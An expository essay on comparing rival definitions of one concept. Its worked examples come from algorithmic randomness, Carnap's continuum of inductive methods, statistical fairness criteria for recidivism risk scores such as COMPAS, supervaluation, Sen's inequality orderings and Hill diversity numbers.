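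Derivatives are linked to betting because slopes behave like a gambler's capital. Suppose f never decreases, and let d(σ) be the average slope of f over the interval of numbers whose binary digits begin with σ. The slope over an interval is the average of the slopes over its two halves, so d is a fair betting strategy. If the slopes grow without limit as the intervals close in on z, a gambler who uses d wins an unlimited amount by betting on the digits of z. The harder part was handling the other small intervals around z, which do not line up with binary digits but still affect the derivative. Brattka and colleagues did this by also betting with shifted and rescaled intervals.

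Other classes of functions lead to other notions of randomness. A function has bounded variation if its total rise and fall is finite. Osvald Demuth showed in 1975, in the language of constructive mathematics, that the points where every computable function of this kind has a derivative are exactly the Martin-Löf random points. Brattka and colleagues later gave a new proof. Jason Rute, and independently Noopur Pathak, Cristóbal Rojas and Stephen Simpson, found the class that matches Schnorr randomness.

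| Notion | Martingales that must not succeed | Functions that all have derivatives at exactly these points |
|---|---|---|
| Martin-Löf | Those an algorithm can approximate from below | Computable functions of bounded variation |
| Computable | Computable ones | Computable functions that never decrease |
| Schnorr | Computable ones that outpace some computable rate | Absolutely continuous functions that an algorithm can approximate closely in total variation |

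Every function of bounded variation is the difference of two functions that never decrease. If those two functions could always be chosen to be computable when the original is, the first two rows would agree. But Martin-Löf and computable randomness differ, so some computable functions of bounded variation are not the difference of two computable functions that never decrease.

### Whether Martin-Löf randomness should be the standard

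Christopher Porter (2012), in *Mathematical and Philosophical Perspectives on Algorithmic Randomness*, argues that no single definition of randomness can serve every purpose. Some people wanted a definition in order to solve problems within a particular theory of probability. Others wanted examples of sequences with the properties that randomly chosen sequences typically have. A third use, measuring how much randomness a theorem about "almost every" point requires, needs several definitions. If we put Martin-Löf randomness into the theorem about functions that never decrease, all the computable ones still have derivatives at the random points. But they also all have derivatives at some points that are not random, so only one direction of the theorem holds.

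Porter also appeals to what he calls the "indefinite contractibility" of randomness. Gregory Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually halts, is Martin-Löf random. Yet an algorithm can approximate it from below by running programs and adding up the probabilities of those that halt. Anyone who finds this too orderly can adopt a stricter definition that excludes Ω, then a stricter one still, with no natural stopping point. If every set of probability zero counted as a test, no sequence would be random, because the set containing just that sequence has probability zero.

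Porter concludes that no definition both yields a definite collection of random sequences and captures everything mathematicians have found significant about randomness. This test is demanding. Turing's definition of computation would fail a similar one, because it leaves speed unspecified until someone specifies the machine, yet it is still the standard definition. Porter's stronger argument is that those who call Martin-Löf randomness the correct definition must give an account of the intuitive idea that is precise and detailed enough to rule out the rivals. In *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), he drops intuition as the criterion and proposes judging each definition by whether it captures a notion of what is typical "almost everywhere".

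The case for Martin-Löf randomness starts from the agreement of different definitions, as it does for computability. Besides the definitions by tests and by betting, there is one by compression. Let K(σ) be the length of the shortest program that produces σ, where no allowed program is the beginning of another. Leonid Levin and Schnorr proved that A is Martin-Löf random exactly when there is a constant c such that K(A↾n) ≥ n − c for all n. The article *Randomness* treats this kind of agreement as evidence that Martin-Löf's definition matches the intuitive notion.

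The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* adds several arguments against Schnorr's alternative. Martin-Löf's definition has a universal test, which every non-random sequence fails, but Schnorr's does not. There is a Schnorr random sequence in which the digits at even places can be computed from those at odd places, and vice versa. In a Martin-Löf random sequence, knowing one of these halves doesn't help predict the other. Worst of all, in some Schnorr random sequences a computable rule for choosing places selects digits with the wrong frequencies, which a gambler could exploit, though only very slowly.

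Schnorr could accept most of this, since he thought that a failure of randomness nobody could detect should not count. Computable randomness avoids the problem with frequencies, because a gambler who exploited them would win without limit. But it has no universal test either. For any computable martingale, one can compute a sequence that keeps going against its bets, and that sequence is not random because it is computable. Some computably random sequences also have halves that can each be computed from the other. Martin-Löf randomness is not the only notion on which different definitions agree. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, characterise both Martin-Löf and Schnorr randomness by when the forecasts of different probability measures merge.

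Variants of the Turing machine compute the same functions, but Franklin and Porter observe that technical changes to Martin-Löf's definition of randomness often produce a different class of sequences. In *A Church-Turing Thesis for Randomness?*, Franklin (2021) considers three properties that random sequences ought to have. She finds that Martin-Löf random sequences do not necessarily have them to a greater degree than other kinds of random sequences, and she thinks consensus on one definition is unlikely. Martin-Löf randomness is a sensible default for anyone who needs only one notion, but it cannot replace computable randomness in the theorem about functions that never decrease.

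### A question that stayed open until November 2026

Sometimes nobody knows whether two candidates coincide. Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness is like computable randomness, except that the gambler may bet on the digits in any order, choosing each position based on the digits seen so far, and may look at a digit without betting on it. Every Martin-Löf random sequence is also random in this sense. *Separations of non-monotonic randomness notions* (2009) describes the question of whether the converse holds as one of the major open problems in the field.

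Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness and Martin-Löf randomness seemed very close. Merkle, Miller and colleagues (2006), in *Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness and stochasticity*, proved that if a computable rule splits a Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence in two, at least one of the halves is Martin-Löf random. Whether the two notions coincide was still an open question in October 2026, when Petrović (2026), in *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?*, found a computable way to encode sequences so that, whenever a sequence is not Martin-Löf random, one of two fixed betting strategies wins on each of its encoded versions. If the notions coincided, Martin-Löf's definition would have an equivalent in terms of fully computable betting, which would answer much of Schnorr's objection.

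In *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*, Liu and Meng (2026) proved in November, with help from the language model GPT-6.2 Astra, that some Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequences are not Martin-Löf random, so the two concepts do not coincide. They illustrate the difference with three fair digits whose sum must be even. Anyone can check the sum once all three digits are visible. A gambler can look at two of the digits and double their money on the third, but only if they find out which positions are linked while the third is still hidden.

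Liu and Meng imposed systems of such equations on infinitely many separate blocks of digits and chose the remaining digits by fair coin flips. A system of r independent equations holds with probability 2⁻ʳ, and there are 2ᵈ programs of length d that might describe one. If the mth level of a test includes only systems with r ≥ 2d + m + 1, the total probability at that level is at most the sum of 2ᵈ × 2⁻⁽²ᵈ⁺ᵐ⁺¹⁾ over all d, which is 2⁻ᵐ, as a Martin-Löf test requires. The test can therefore cover every suitable system without anyone knowing which ones are in use, and all the constructed sequences fail it. A gambler, by contrast, has to find the blocks, and Liu and Meng chose each block from a long list of candidates in which any given position seldom appears. Only a small part of the gambler's stakes therefore falls on digits the equations have already determined, and with probability one the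 winnings stay bounded.

This proof shows that the candidates differ, but not how much the difference matters. Liu and Meng point out that some existing theorems assume one notion and some the other, so researchers can no longer hope the two assumptions are equivalent. That is a reason to keep both names within the theory. A stronger reason would be a property from ordinary analysis that held at exactly the Kolmogorov–Loveland random points.

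### A procedure for comparing candidates

1. List what people need the concept for, such as theorems, classifications or decisions. Do this before comparing the candidates, because afterwards it is tempting to add or drop purposes to suit a favourite.
2. Look for a proof that the candidates coincide and for a case where they differ. Outside mathematics a proof is rarely available. Two definitions of poverty may agree about every household in a survey and disagree about the next one, so report only that they agree on the cases examined.
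3. If they coincide, treat them as one concept. Then check separately whether it fits the vague idea, by altering the definitions slightly and by looking for clear cases that all of them leave out.
4. If they differ, swap one for the other in every item on the list. If nothing is lost, choose the more convenient one and say that the choice is arbitrary. If a theorem becomes false or weaker, or a decision changes for the worse, keep both and record which purpose each one serves.
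5. If there is neither a proof nor a case where they differ, give the candidates separate names and leave the question open.

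## Building candidate definitions and stating their trade-offs

The rival definitions of randomness accumulated over decades, as mathematicians objected to one another's proposals. An explicator can also deliberately build a family, a set of candidate definitions offered together for one vague term. One way is to put an adjustable number into a definition and vary it. Another is to list the demands people make on the vague term and turn each into a separate definition. Both methods produce candidates easily, but many of them will be useless. A family therefore needs a trade-off statement, an account of each candidate's advantages and disadvantages and the purposes it suits best.

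### Varying a number in one definition

Carnap had proposed c* in 1950 as an explicatum for the logical concept of probability, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* quotes him denying that it had to be the best one possible. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) he described infinitely many alternatives. Suppose that things come in k kinds, and that someone has observed s things, of which s_i belonged to kind i. The degree to which this evidence confirms that the next thing belongs to kind i is

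(s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ),

where λ is any number from zero upwards, or infinity.

In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, Lewis pictures λ as the size of an imaginary sample, divided equally among the kinds, that is added to the real sample before taking the frequency in the two together. The imaginary sample dominates while the real one is small and hardly matters once the real one is large, so a high λ suits someone who wants to be cautious about learning from experience.

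If every ball is either black or white, and 8 of the first 10 are black, then the formula with λ = 0 gives 0.80, the observed frequency. Carnap called this the straight rule. With λ = 2 it gives 9/12, or 0.75, which is the value of c*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and induction* identifies c* with Laplace's much older rule of succession. With λ = 10 the result is 13/20, or 0.65. An infinite λ gives 0.5 whatever colours have been observed, which is the scheme of equal weights that Carnap rejected.

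Which of these estimates is closest to the truth depends on the true frequency of black balls, and we can work out exactly how. Let r be that frequency and suppose that the draws are independent. The number of black balls in s draws then has an average of sr and a variance of sr(1 − r). Dividing by s + λ gives the estimate a variance of sr(1 − r)/(s + λ)². The estimate's average is (sr + λ/k)/(s + λ), which misses r by λ(1/k − r)/(s + λ). The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of this miss:

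[s·r(1 − r) + λ²(1/k − r)²] / (s + λ)².

The first term in the numerator comes from chance variation in the draws, and a higher λ reduces its effect by enlarging the denominator. The second comes from the imaginary sample, which pulls the estimate towards 1/k whether or not the true value is 1/k. Carnap used nearly the same measure, averaged over all the kinds, and for two kinds his formula reduces to this one.

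With ten draws and two kinds, the expected squared errors are as follows.

| True frequency of black | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0250 | 0.0174 | 0.0063 |
| 0.8 | 0.0160 | 0.0136 | 0.0265 |
| 0.9 | 0.0090 | 0.0107 | 0.0423 |

Each value of λ has the lowest error in one row. Among these three, λ = 10 does best when the true frequency is between about 0.30 and 0.70, λ = 2 does best when it is between about 0.14 and 0.30 or between about 0.70 and 0.86, and λ = 0 does best when it is below about 0.14 or above about 0.86.

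Calculus shows that, with two colours of ball, the best λ at frequency r is r(1 − r)/(1/2 − r)², whatever the size of the sample. This is infinite at r = 0.5, 5.25 at 0.7 and about 0.56 at 0.9, and it reaches zero only if all the balls are the same colour. A candidate is dominated if a rival does at least as well at every frequency and better at one or more. No candidate in this family is dominated, because every λ is the best choice at some frequency.

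A candidate should do better on average in some circumstance that its supporters can describe, and an occasional lucky win doesn't count. Carnap correctly remarked in 1950 that no inductive method does worse than another in every conceivable world, but that is a weak reason to include a method. For example, a rule that ignores the first five draws and reports the frequency in the last five beats the straight rule whenever the first five happen to be misleading. Nobody has a reason to include this rule, because its expected squared error is r(1 − r)/5, which is double that of the straight rule unless all the balls are the same colour, in which case both are zero.

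Varying a number also produces differences too small to matter. For 8 black balls in 10 draws, λ = 2 and λ = 2.1 give 0.750 and 0.748, so there is no need to offer both. Even when the values of λ are well spaced, the estimates converge as evidence accumulates. After 800 black balls in 1,000 draws, the estimates for λ = 0, 2 and 10 all lie between 0.797 and 0.800. The choice of λ therefore matters mainly for small samples, and three or four values are probably enough to show a reader what difference it makes.

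### Choosing a value of λ

Someone who knew the true frequency could calculate the best λ from the formula, but would then not need an estimate. In 1952 Carnap treated the choice of λ as practical. People could replace their inductive method as they would a saw or a car, if it had served them badly and they had found one they preferred. He later favoured a more principled choice, which people would make along with that of a theoretical framework.

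Lewis asked whether inductive methods could be used to choose among themselves. An inductive method can estimate any quantity, including the accuracy of inductive methods. If the method someone trusts gives another method a higher estimated accuracy than its own, that person has a reason to switch. Lewis calls a method immodest if it gives no other method a higher estimated accuracy than its own, and he argues that only an immodest method is worth trusting. He proved that, under Carnap's measure of accuracy and given any particular sample, exactly one value of λ yields an immodest method.

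Although this seems to support monism by leaving one acceptable member of the family for each body of evidence, the immodest method is the straight rule when the sample is empty or all of one colour. Someone who uses that rule after seeing a single black ball is certain that all the others are black, and so expects the rule to make no errors. Carnap thought such certainty might be tolerable after a very large sample but not otherwise, and Lewis considered it plainly unreasonable. Lewis concluded that at least one of the assumptions behind the result had to be rejected, possibly the restriction to Carnap's family or the choice of squared error.

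The comparison depends on the measure of loss, so a statement of the trade-off is incomplete without it. Squared error penalises mistaken certainty fairly lightly, since it cannot exceed 1 here. A logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability assigned to the actual outcome approaches zero. With that penalty, the straight rule has an infinite expected loss at every frequency strictly between 0 and 1, because ten balls of one colour can always be followed by a ball of the other, to which the rule assigned probability 0. At r = 0.9, the straight rule therefore beats λ = 10 on squared error but does infinitely worse on logarithmic loss.

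### Turning each demand into a candidate

All the members of Carnap's family serve the same purpose and differ in a single number. Other vague terms have to meet different kinds of demands, so their candidate definitions can't be produced by varying one number. Fairness in prediction is the best-studied example. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the dispute to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and found that they could not all be satisfied at once.

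The dispute revived in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that gives criminal defendants in the United States a score for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Each side appealed to a different demand, and we can make each demand exact. For a tool that labels everyone either high-risk or low-risk:

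- Equal predictive value: among people with a high-risk label, the share who reoffend is the same in each group.
- Equal false positive rates: among people who do not reoffend, the share with a high-risk label is the same in each group.
- Equal false negative rates: among people who reoffend, the share with a low-risk label is the same in each group.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that the maxim of treating like cases alike fits both sides, because people can be alike in their label or in what they go on to do.

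Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the three demands conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates, unless the tool makes no mistakes. The proof uses only counting. Let p be a group's base rate (the share of its N members who reoffend), PPV the predictive value of a high-risk label, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates.

1. The tool correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) people high-risk.
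2. These people make up a share PPV of everyone with a high-risk label. So for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with the label who do not reoffend.
3. The group has (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Dividing the number of mistaken high-risk labels by this gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless PPV or FNR is 1. In the data Chouldechova used, which covered 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years.

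Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 400 of them. Because its PPV is 0.8, it also wrongly flags 100 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 20%. In the second group, it flags 160 of the 200 who reoffend and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, or 5%.

A designer can close that gap only by creating another. The table gives one example of each choice, listing the higher-risk group's figure first.

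| Demands the tool meets | Predictive value | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal predictive value and false negative rates | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% | 20%, 20% |
| Equal false positive and false negative rates | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| Equal predictive value and false positive rates | 80%, 80% | 5%, 5% | 80%, 20% |

The designer could produce the last row by relabelling a random three-quarters of the first group's high-risk people as low-risk. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns about this kind of change, in which worse predictions for a group lower its false positive rate. The rate can also fall without helping anyone. If the police arrested another 500 people from the first group who would never reoffend, and the tool labelled them all low-risk, the group's false positive rate in the first row would drop from 20% to 10%, even though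 the same 100 people would still have the wrong label.

### Scores and small tolerances

The conflict also arises when people receive scores between 0 and 1 instead of being divided into high and low risk. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions on such scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Calibration within groups requires that 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. One balance condition requires people who reoffend to have the same average score in both groups, and the other requires the same for people who do not reoffend.

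Let y be the average score of those who reoffend and x the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so p = py + (1 − p)x, and therefore

p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x.

Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. If prediction is imperfect, x and 1 − y are both above zero, and p/(1 − p) has to equal x/(1 − y) in each group, so the base rates must be equal. A score can therefore meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet the conditions only if the data are close to one of those two cases. They declined to recommend which condition to give up.

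*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers tolerated small disparities and found many models that nearly met all the supposedly incompatible criteria. An imaginary tool applied to two groups with the Broward County base rates shows how this can happen. If the tool has a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups, its false positive rates are 45% and 28%, a gap of 17 points. If a stricter threshold for the first group raises its predictive value to 65% and its false negative rate to 40%, its false positive rate falls to 34%. The gaps between the groups on all three measures are then five or six points. A tolerance that small might satisfy a court or an employer, but if the base rates were 0.5 and 0.2, the tolerance would have to be much larger.

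### Hedden's objection

These results look like good evidence for explicative pluralism about fairness, because several exact concepts each express a demand that people recognise, and nobody can satisfy them all. Hedden disputes this inference. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he lists eleven such criteria and argues that ten of them are not requirements of fairness. If he is right, the theorem shows that one possible requirement of fairness conflicts with some other statistics, which does not establish that there are several kinds of fairness.

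His argument rests on an imaginary case. Everyone gets a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method is to use the number on the label as the score and predict heads if it is above 0.5. No method could predict better, and it doesn't use the room, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

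Suppose that room A has 12 coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 with a 0.125 chance, while room B has 10 coins with a 0.6 chance and 10 with a 0.4 chance. Suppose also that the coins land in exactly these proportions. Ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. In room A, 9 of the 12 predictions of heads come true, compared with 6 of 10 in room B. The false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. Every criterion on Hedden's list fails except calibration within groups. This happens because room A's coins are easier to predict, and error rates depend on how easy the cases are as well as on how the predictor treats people.

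Hedden qualifies his conclusion. He allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, for example because they suggest that a tool relies on race. His conclusion applies only to predictions, and he accepts that people can use a fair prediction to make unfair decisions. He also doubts that calibration is sufficient for fairness.

In an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics of Hedden's argument point out that a coin's label gives information about only one person, while most machine learning predicts what someone will do from data about similar people. They conclude that the argument does not carry over to most such systems. Hedden has a second version of the case, in which a calibrated algorithm predicts any behaviour from any features and people still enter the rooms at random. This helps, but he has to assume that each score matches the individual's own probability,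 which real tools do not guarantee.

The random rooms may be a bigger weakness. Hedden acknowledges that race is unlike a room, because race has been a basis for oppression and affects the features people have. He answers that a single counterexample refutes a claim about what fairness requires, which is correct if the claim covers all groups. But a defender of equal error rates could limit the claim to groups that have suffered injustice, and then the coins would not be a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proposals that go in roughly this direction. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonable cost to others. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King ask whether the people who use a tool care equally about each group, and treat a difference between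 groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that they do not.

Chouldechova's analysis of sentencing gives such views a concrete harm to cite. If a high-risk label adds twelve months to a sentence, and the false positive rates are 20% in one group and 5% in another, people who would never have reoffended serve an average of 2.4 extra months in the first group and 0.6 in the second. Hedden could reply that attaching payoffs to the coins would not make the coin predictions unfair either, and that anyone who objects to the extra months should change the sentencing policy. Both sides can accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether the unfairness belongs to the tool, the policy or the society that produced the different base rates.

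### Whether calibration survives

Other critics attack calibration, the one criterion that Hedden keeps. He argues that a calibrated score has the same value as evidence whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that people belong to many groups at once. Suppose that 60% of the men and 60% of the women with a score of 0.6 reoffend. Among people with that score, 80% of those under 25 may still reoffend, and only 40% of those who are older. A judge therefore cannot tell from calibration by sex what the score means for a woman of 22. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor we can define a group made up of the people it got wrong.

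Reichenbach faced the same difficulty in deciding which class of theories to place a new theory in. Hedden might answer that fairness concerns only certain groups, such as races, but Hu argues that Hedden would have to defend this claim. Hu thinks the objection also counts against Hedden's opponents, because it undermines every attempt to derive fairness to individuals from statistics about groups. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects calibration for a different reason. People do not usually think that a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and he sees no reason to hold algorithms to another standard.

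Some philosophers look for new candidates instead. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart replace calibration with a condition they call Spanning. *Spanning in and Spacing out?* (2024) defines it as the requirement that a group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores its members receive. Their *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (2024) shows that calibration implies Spanning and that Spanning is compatible with equal error rates even outside trivial cases. The trade-off is that Spanning rules out very little. A tool that gives at least one member of each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1 satisfies Spanning regardless of everyone else's scores.

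In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, then for any finite list of comparisons that the groups pass, there is a further comparison that they fail. They take this to show that no finite checklist can certify fairness. The theorem establishes that no such checklist can certify that two groups are statistically alike. The conclusion about fairness follows only if any statistical difference is unfair, which is the point in dispute. Hedden's coin example gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because the two rooms differ in their data and yet nobody in them has a complaint.

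As of late 2026, no one seriously disputes the mathematics, but philosophers still disagree about what it implies. Calibration probably has the strongest claim to be a requirement on predictions, though that claim is contested. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the whole debate is misdirected because an algorithm's statistical properties are at best vaguely connected to what happens to people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers often talk past one another because they have not explained what they think fairness requires.

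Hedden seems right that a proof of conflict cannot by itself support pluralism, because anyone can write down exact conditions that conflict. A pluralist about fairness needs a separate argument that each condition can be a requirement of fairness in some use of the tool. The best argument available for equal error rates concerns decisions that burden members of disadvantaged groups, while the best one for calibration concerns what a judge may infer from a score. If those are different topics, then predictive fairness and fair decision-making may be separate explicanda, like the two concepts of probability, and each could still have one best explicatum.

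### What a trade-off statement must contain

People who disagree about whether equal error rates are a kind of fairness can still agree on what a designer gains and loses by requiring them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) constructs an example with a calibrated score and two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. At a shared threshold of 0.50, the groups' false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and their false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and lowers its false negative rate to 26.6%. The next table gives the trade-offs of this change and of switching from λ = 0 to λ = 10.

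| | λ = 10 instead of λ = 0 | Separate thresholds instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimating a frequency from ten draws | Making errors equally common in both groups |
| Gain | Expected squared error falls from 0.025 to 0.006 if the true frequency is 0.5 | Both error rates agree to within two points |
| Loss | Expected squared error rises from 0.009 to 0.042 if the true frequency is 0.9 | A high-risk label in the second group is right 54% of the time, down from 69% |
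| Cases of disagreement | Small, lopsided samples | Members of the second group who score between 0.30 and 0.50 |
| Status of the conflict | Proved for independent draws | Proved for unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, with amounts specific to this example |

The purpose has to be narrow enough to settle what counts as a loss. "Assessing risk" is too broad, because a high-risk label can lead to punishment or to help. Chouldechova mentions a tool in the American federal courts whose high-risk label is meant to bring people help. There, a false positive puts someone in an unnecessary programme and a false negative leaves someone without support, so a group with many false positives may have little reason to object.

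Where possible, gains and losses should be given as amounts in a common unit, because knowing how much two criteria conflict is much more informative than knowing only that they do. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios*, derives lower bounds on some of the disparities that a calibrated model must have, given assumptions about how its predictions are distributed. Matsui Smola and Smola calculate how much predictive information a designer has to sacrifice for each reduction in the differences between groups, and find that the sacrifice grows as the groups' base rates move apart.

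Avoiding a loss on the original criteria can also create one that they do not measure. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) studies people who change their behaviour in response to how a system classifies them. There, a designer can achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive value, but only by attaching different rewards or penalties to the same label in different groups. A list of only the statistical criteria would omit this difference, so the solution would appear to have no drawback.

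Readers can test the statement against their own judgement by considering cases where the definitions give different results. Endorsing equal error rates in general is easier than deciding whether someone with a 40% risk should be labelled high-risk in one group and low-risk in the other.

Finally, anyone stating a trade-off should say whether someone has proved the conflict or only observed it. Chouldechova's identity covers every possible tool, so no tool can avoid the conflict while the base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Proofs also depend on their assumptions. The error formula for λ assumes independent draws, so drawing balls without replacement from a small urn requires a different formula. If a team had only tried fifty models and found that the fairer ones were always less accurate, another model might still be both fairer and more accurate. Researchers who have only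 observed a conflict should list what they tried and on which data, so that others know where to look for a candidate that avoids it.

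## Drawing conclusions without choosing among the candidates

People who know the trade-offs among a family of definitions may still disagree about which one to use. They can often reason without settling this by checking each claim against every definition. If a claim is true under all of them, everyone can accept it, whichever definition they prefer. If it is true under some and false under others, they can report which definitions make it true.

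Carnap's continuum of inductive methods is a simple example. After 8 black balls in 10 draws, λ = 0, 2 and 10 give probabilities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.65 that the next ball is black. People who prefer different values of λ can agree that the next ball is more likely to be black than white, but whether the probability is above 0.7 depends on λ. Averaging the three figures would hide this dependence, and it would amount to choosing another inductive method.

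### Supervaluation

The idea has a precedent in the theory of vagueness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, most philosophers agree that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) proposed, roughly, that a sentence containing such a term is true if it is true on every admissible way of making the term completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. An admissible way has to respect the clear cases, so none applies "bald" to someone with a full head of hair. Fine called truth on all these ways "super-truth", and philosophers call the method supervaluation.

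Suppose a blob of paint is on the border between pink and red, and also on the border of being small. Then "The blob is pink", "The blob is red" and "The blob is small" are each neither true nor false. But "The blob is pink and red" is false and "The blob is pink or red" is true, because every admissible boundary between the colours puts the blob on exactly one side. "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false, because the blob is both under some ways of making the words precise but not under others.

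Fine used such cases against theories that add a third truth value, "indefinite", and calculate a compound sentence's value from the values of its parts. "Pink and red" and "pink and small" each join two indefinite sentences, but only "pink and red" is false. Anyone reasoning with a family of definitions therefore has to evaluate a compound claim separately under each definition.

Ordinary logic applies within each candidate concept, so if premises are true under every candidate, so is anything that follows from them. The conclusion is not guaranteed if one premise is true only under one candidate and another premise only under a different one. The argument that every observation confirms every hypothesis failed in this way, because it treated confirmation as raised probability at one step and as high probability at another.

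Fine later proposed a different theory about how vagueness affects a range of cases rather than a single case. An explicator can use the method without accepting either theory. Explicata may reclassify clear cases, as piscis did with whales, so agreement among explicata does not prove anything about what the ordinary word means.

### Sen's intersection of rankings

In *Poverty, Inequality and Unemployment*, the economist Amartya Sen (1973) discussed two estimates of how consumption was distributed in rural India in 1964–65, one from the National Sample Survey and one from the National Council of Applied Economic Research. The poorest tenth had 3.77% of consumption in the council's estimate and 3.48% in the survey's, so the council's estimate showed less inequality by this measure. But it showed more inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and higher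 when the distribution is less equal. The coefficient was 0.32 for the council's estimate and 0.29 for the survey's.

In such cases, Sen took the intersection of the measures, the part of the ranking that they share. In this unanimity ordering, one distribution ranks at least as high as another only if every measure in the family ranks it at least as high. If each measure is consistent, so is the unanimity ordering, because when x beats y and y beats z on every measure, x also beats z on every measure. But the ordering is partial, meaning it can leave pairs unranked, as it does with the two Indian estimates.

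A single comparison can sometimes cover infinitely many measures. The Lorenz curve shows what share of total income goes to the poorest x per cent of people, for every x from 0 to 100. If two distributions have the same total, and the first has a curve that is higher in some places and lower in none, then a finite series of transfers from richer to poorer people would turn the second distribution into the first. Any measure of inequality that falls with every such transfer must therefore be lower for the first distribution, even if nobody has invented that measure yet. The two Indian curves cross, so this result does not apply to them.

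Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, describes political agreement in similar terms. Adam Smith, the Marquis de Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft could all argue for abolishing slavery without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would be like.

### Three communities and the Hill numbers

Ecologists disagree about how much rare species should count towards the diversity of a community. The Hill numbers are a family of measures with one adjustable number, q, for this purpose. If pᵢ is the share of individuals that belong to species i, the Hill number of order q is

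(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The formula is undefined at q = 1, so ecologists use its limit as q approaches 1, which is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). As *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains, a community with a score of k is as diverse as one with k equally common species. At q = 0 the score is the number of species, however rare some of them are. Higher values of q give more weight to common species, and in the limit of infinite q the score depends only on the most common one.

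| Community | Shares of its species | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 5 | 3.41 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| B | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0.8, 0.2 | 2 | 1.65 | 1.47 | 1.25 |

*Beyond species-area curves* (2026) notes that as q rises, a community's score stays the same if all its species are equally common and falls otherwise. B's score therefore stays at 3, while C's never exceeds 2, so B is more diverse than C at every q.

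Comparing A with C takes another step, because A's lowest score is below C's highest. The most common species makes up 60% of individuals in A and 80% in C, and the two most common make up 70% in A and 100% in C. However many of the most common species we include, their combined share is never larger in A than in C. This guarantees that A scores at least as high as C for every q from zero upwards, much as a higher Lorenz curve guarantees agreement among measures of inequality.

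Neither A nor B passes this test against the other. A's score falls steadily from 5 and crosses B's constant 3 when q is about 1.35. An ecologist could therefore report that A and B are both more diverse than C, and that A is more diverse than B for q below about 1.35 and less diverse above that. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) says that such crossings are typical of real data and that two communities' scores can cross any number of times.

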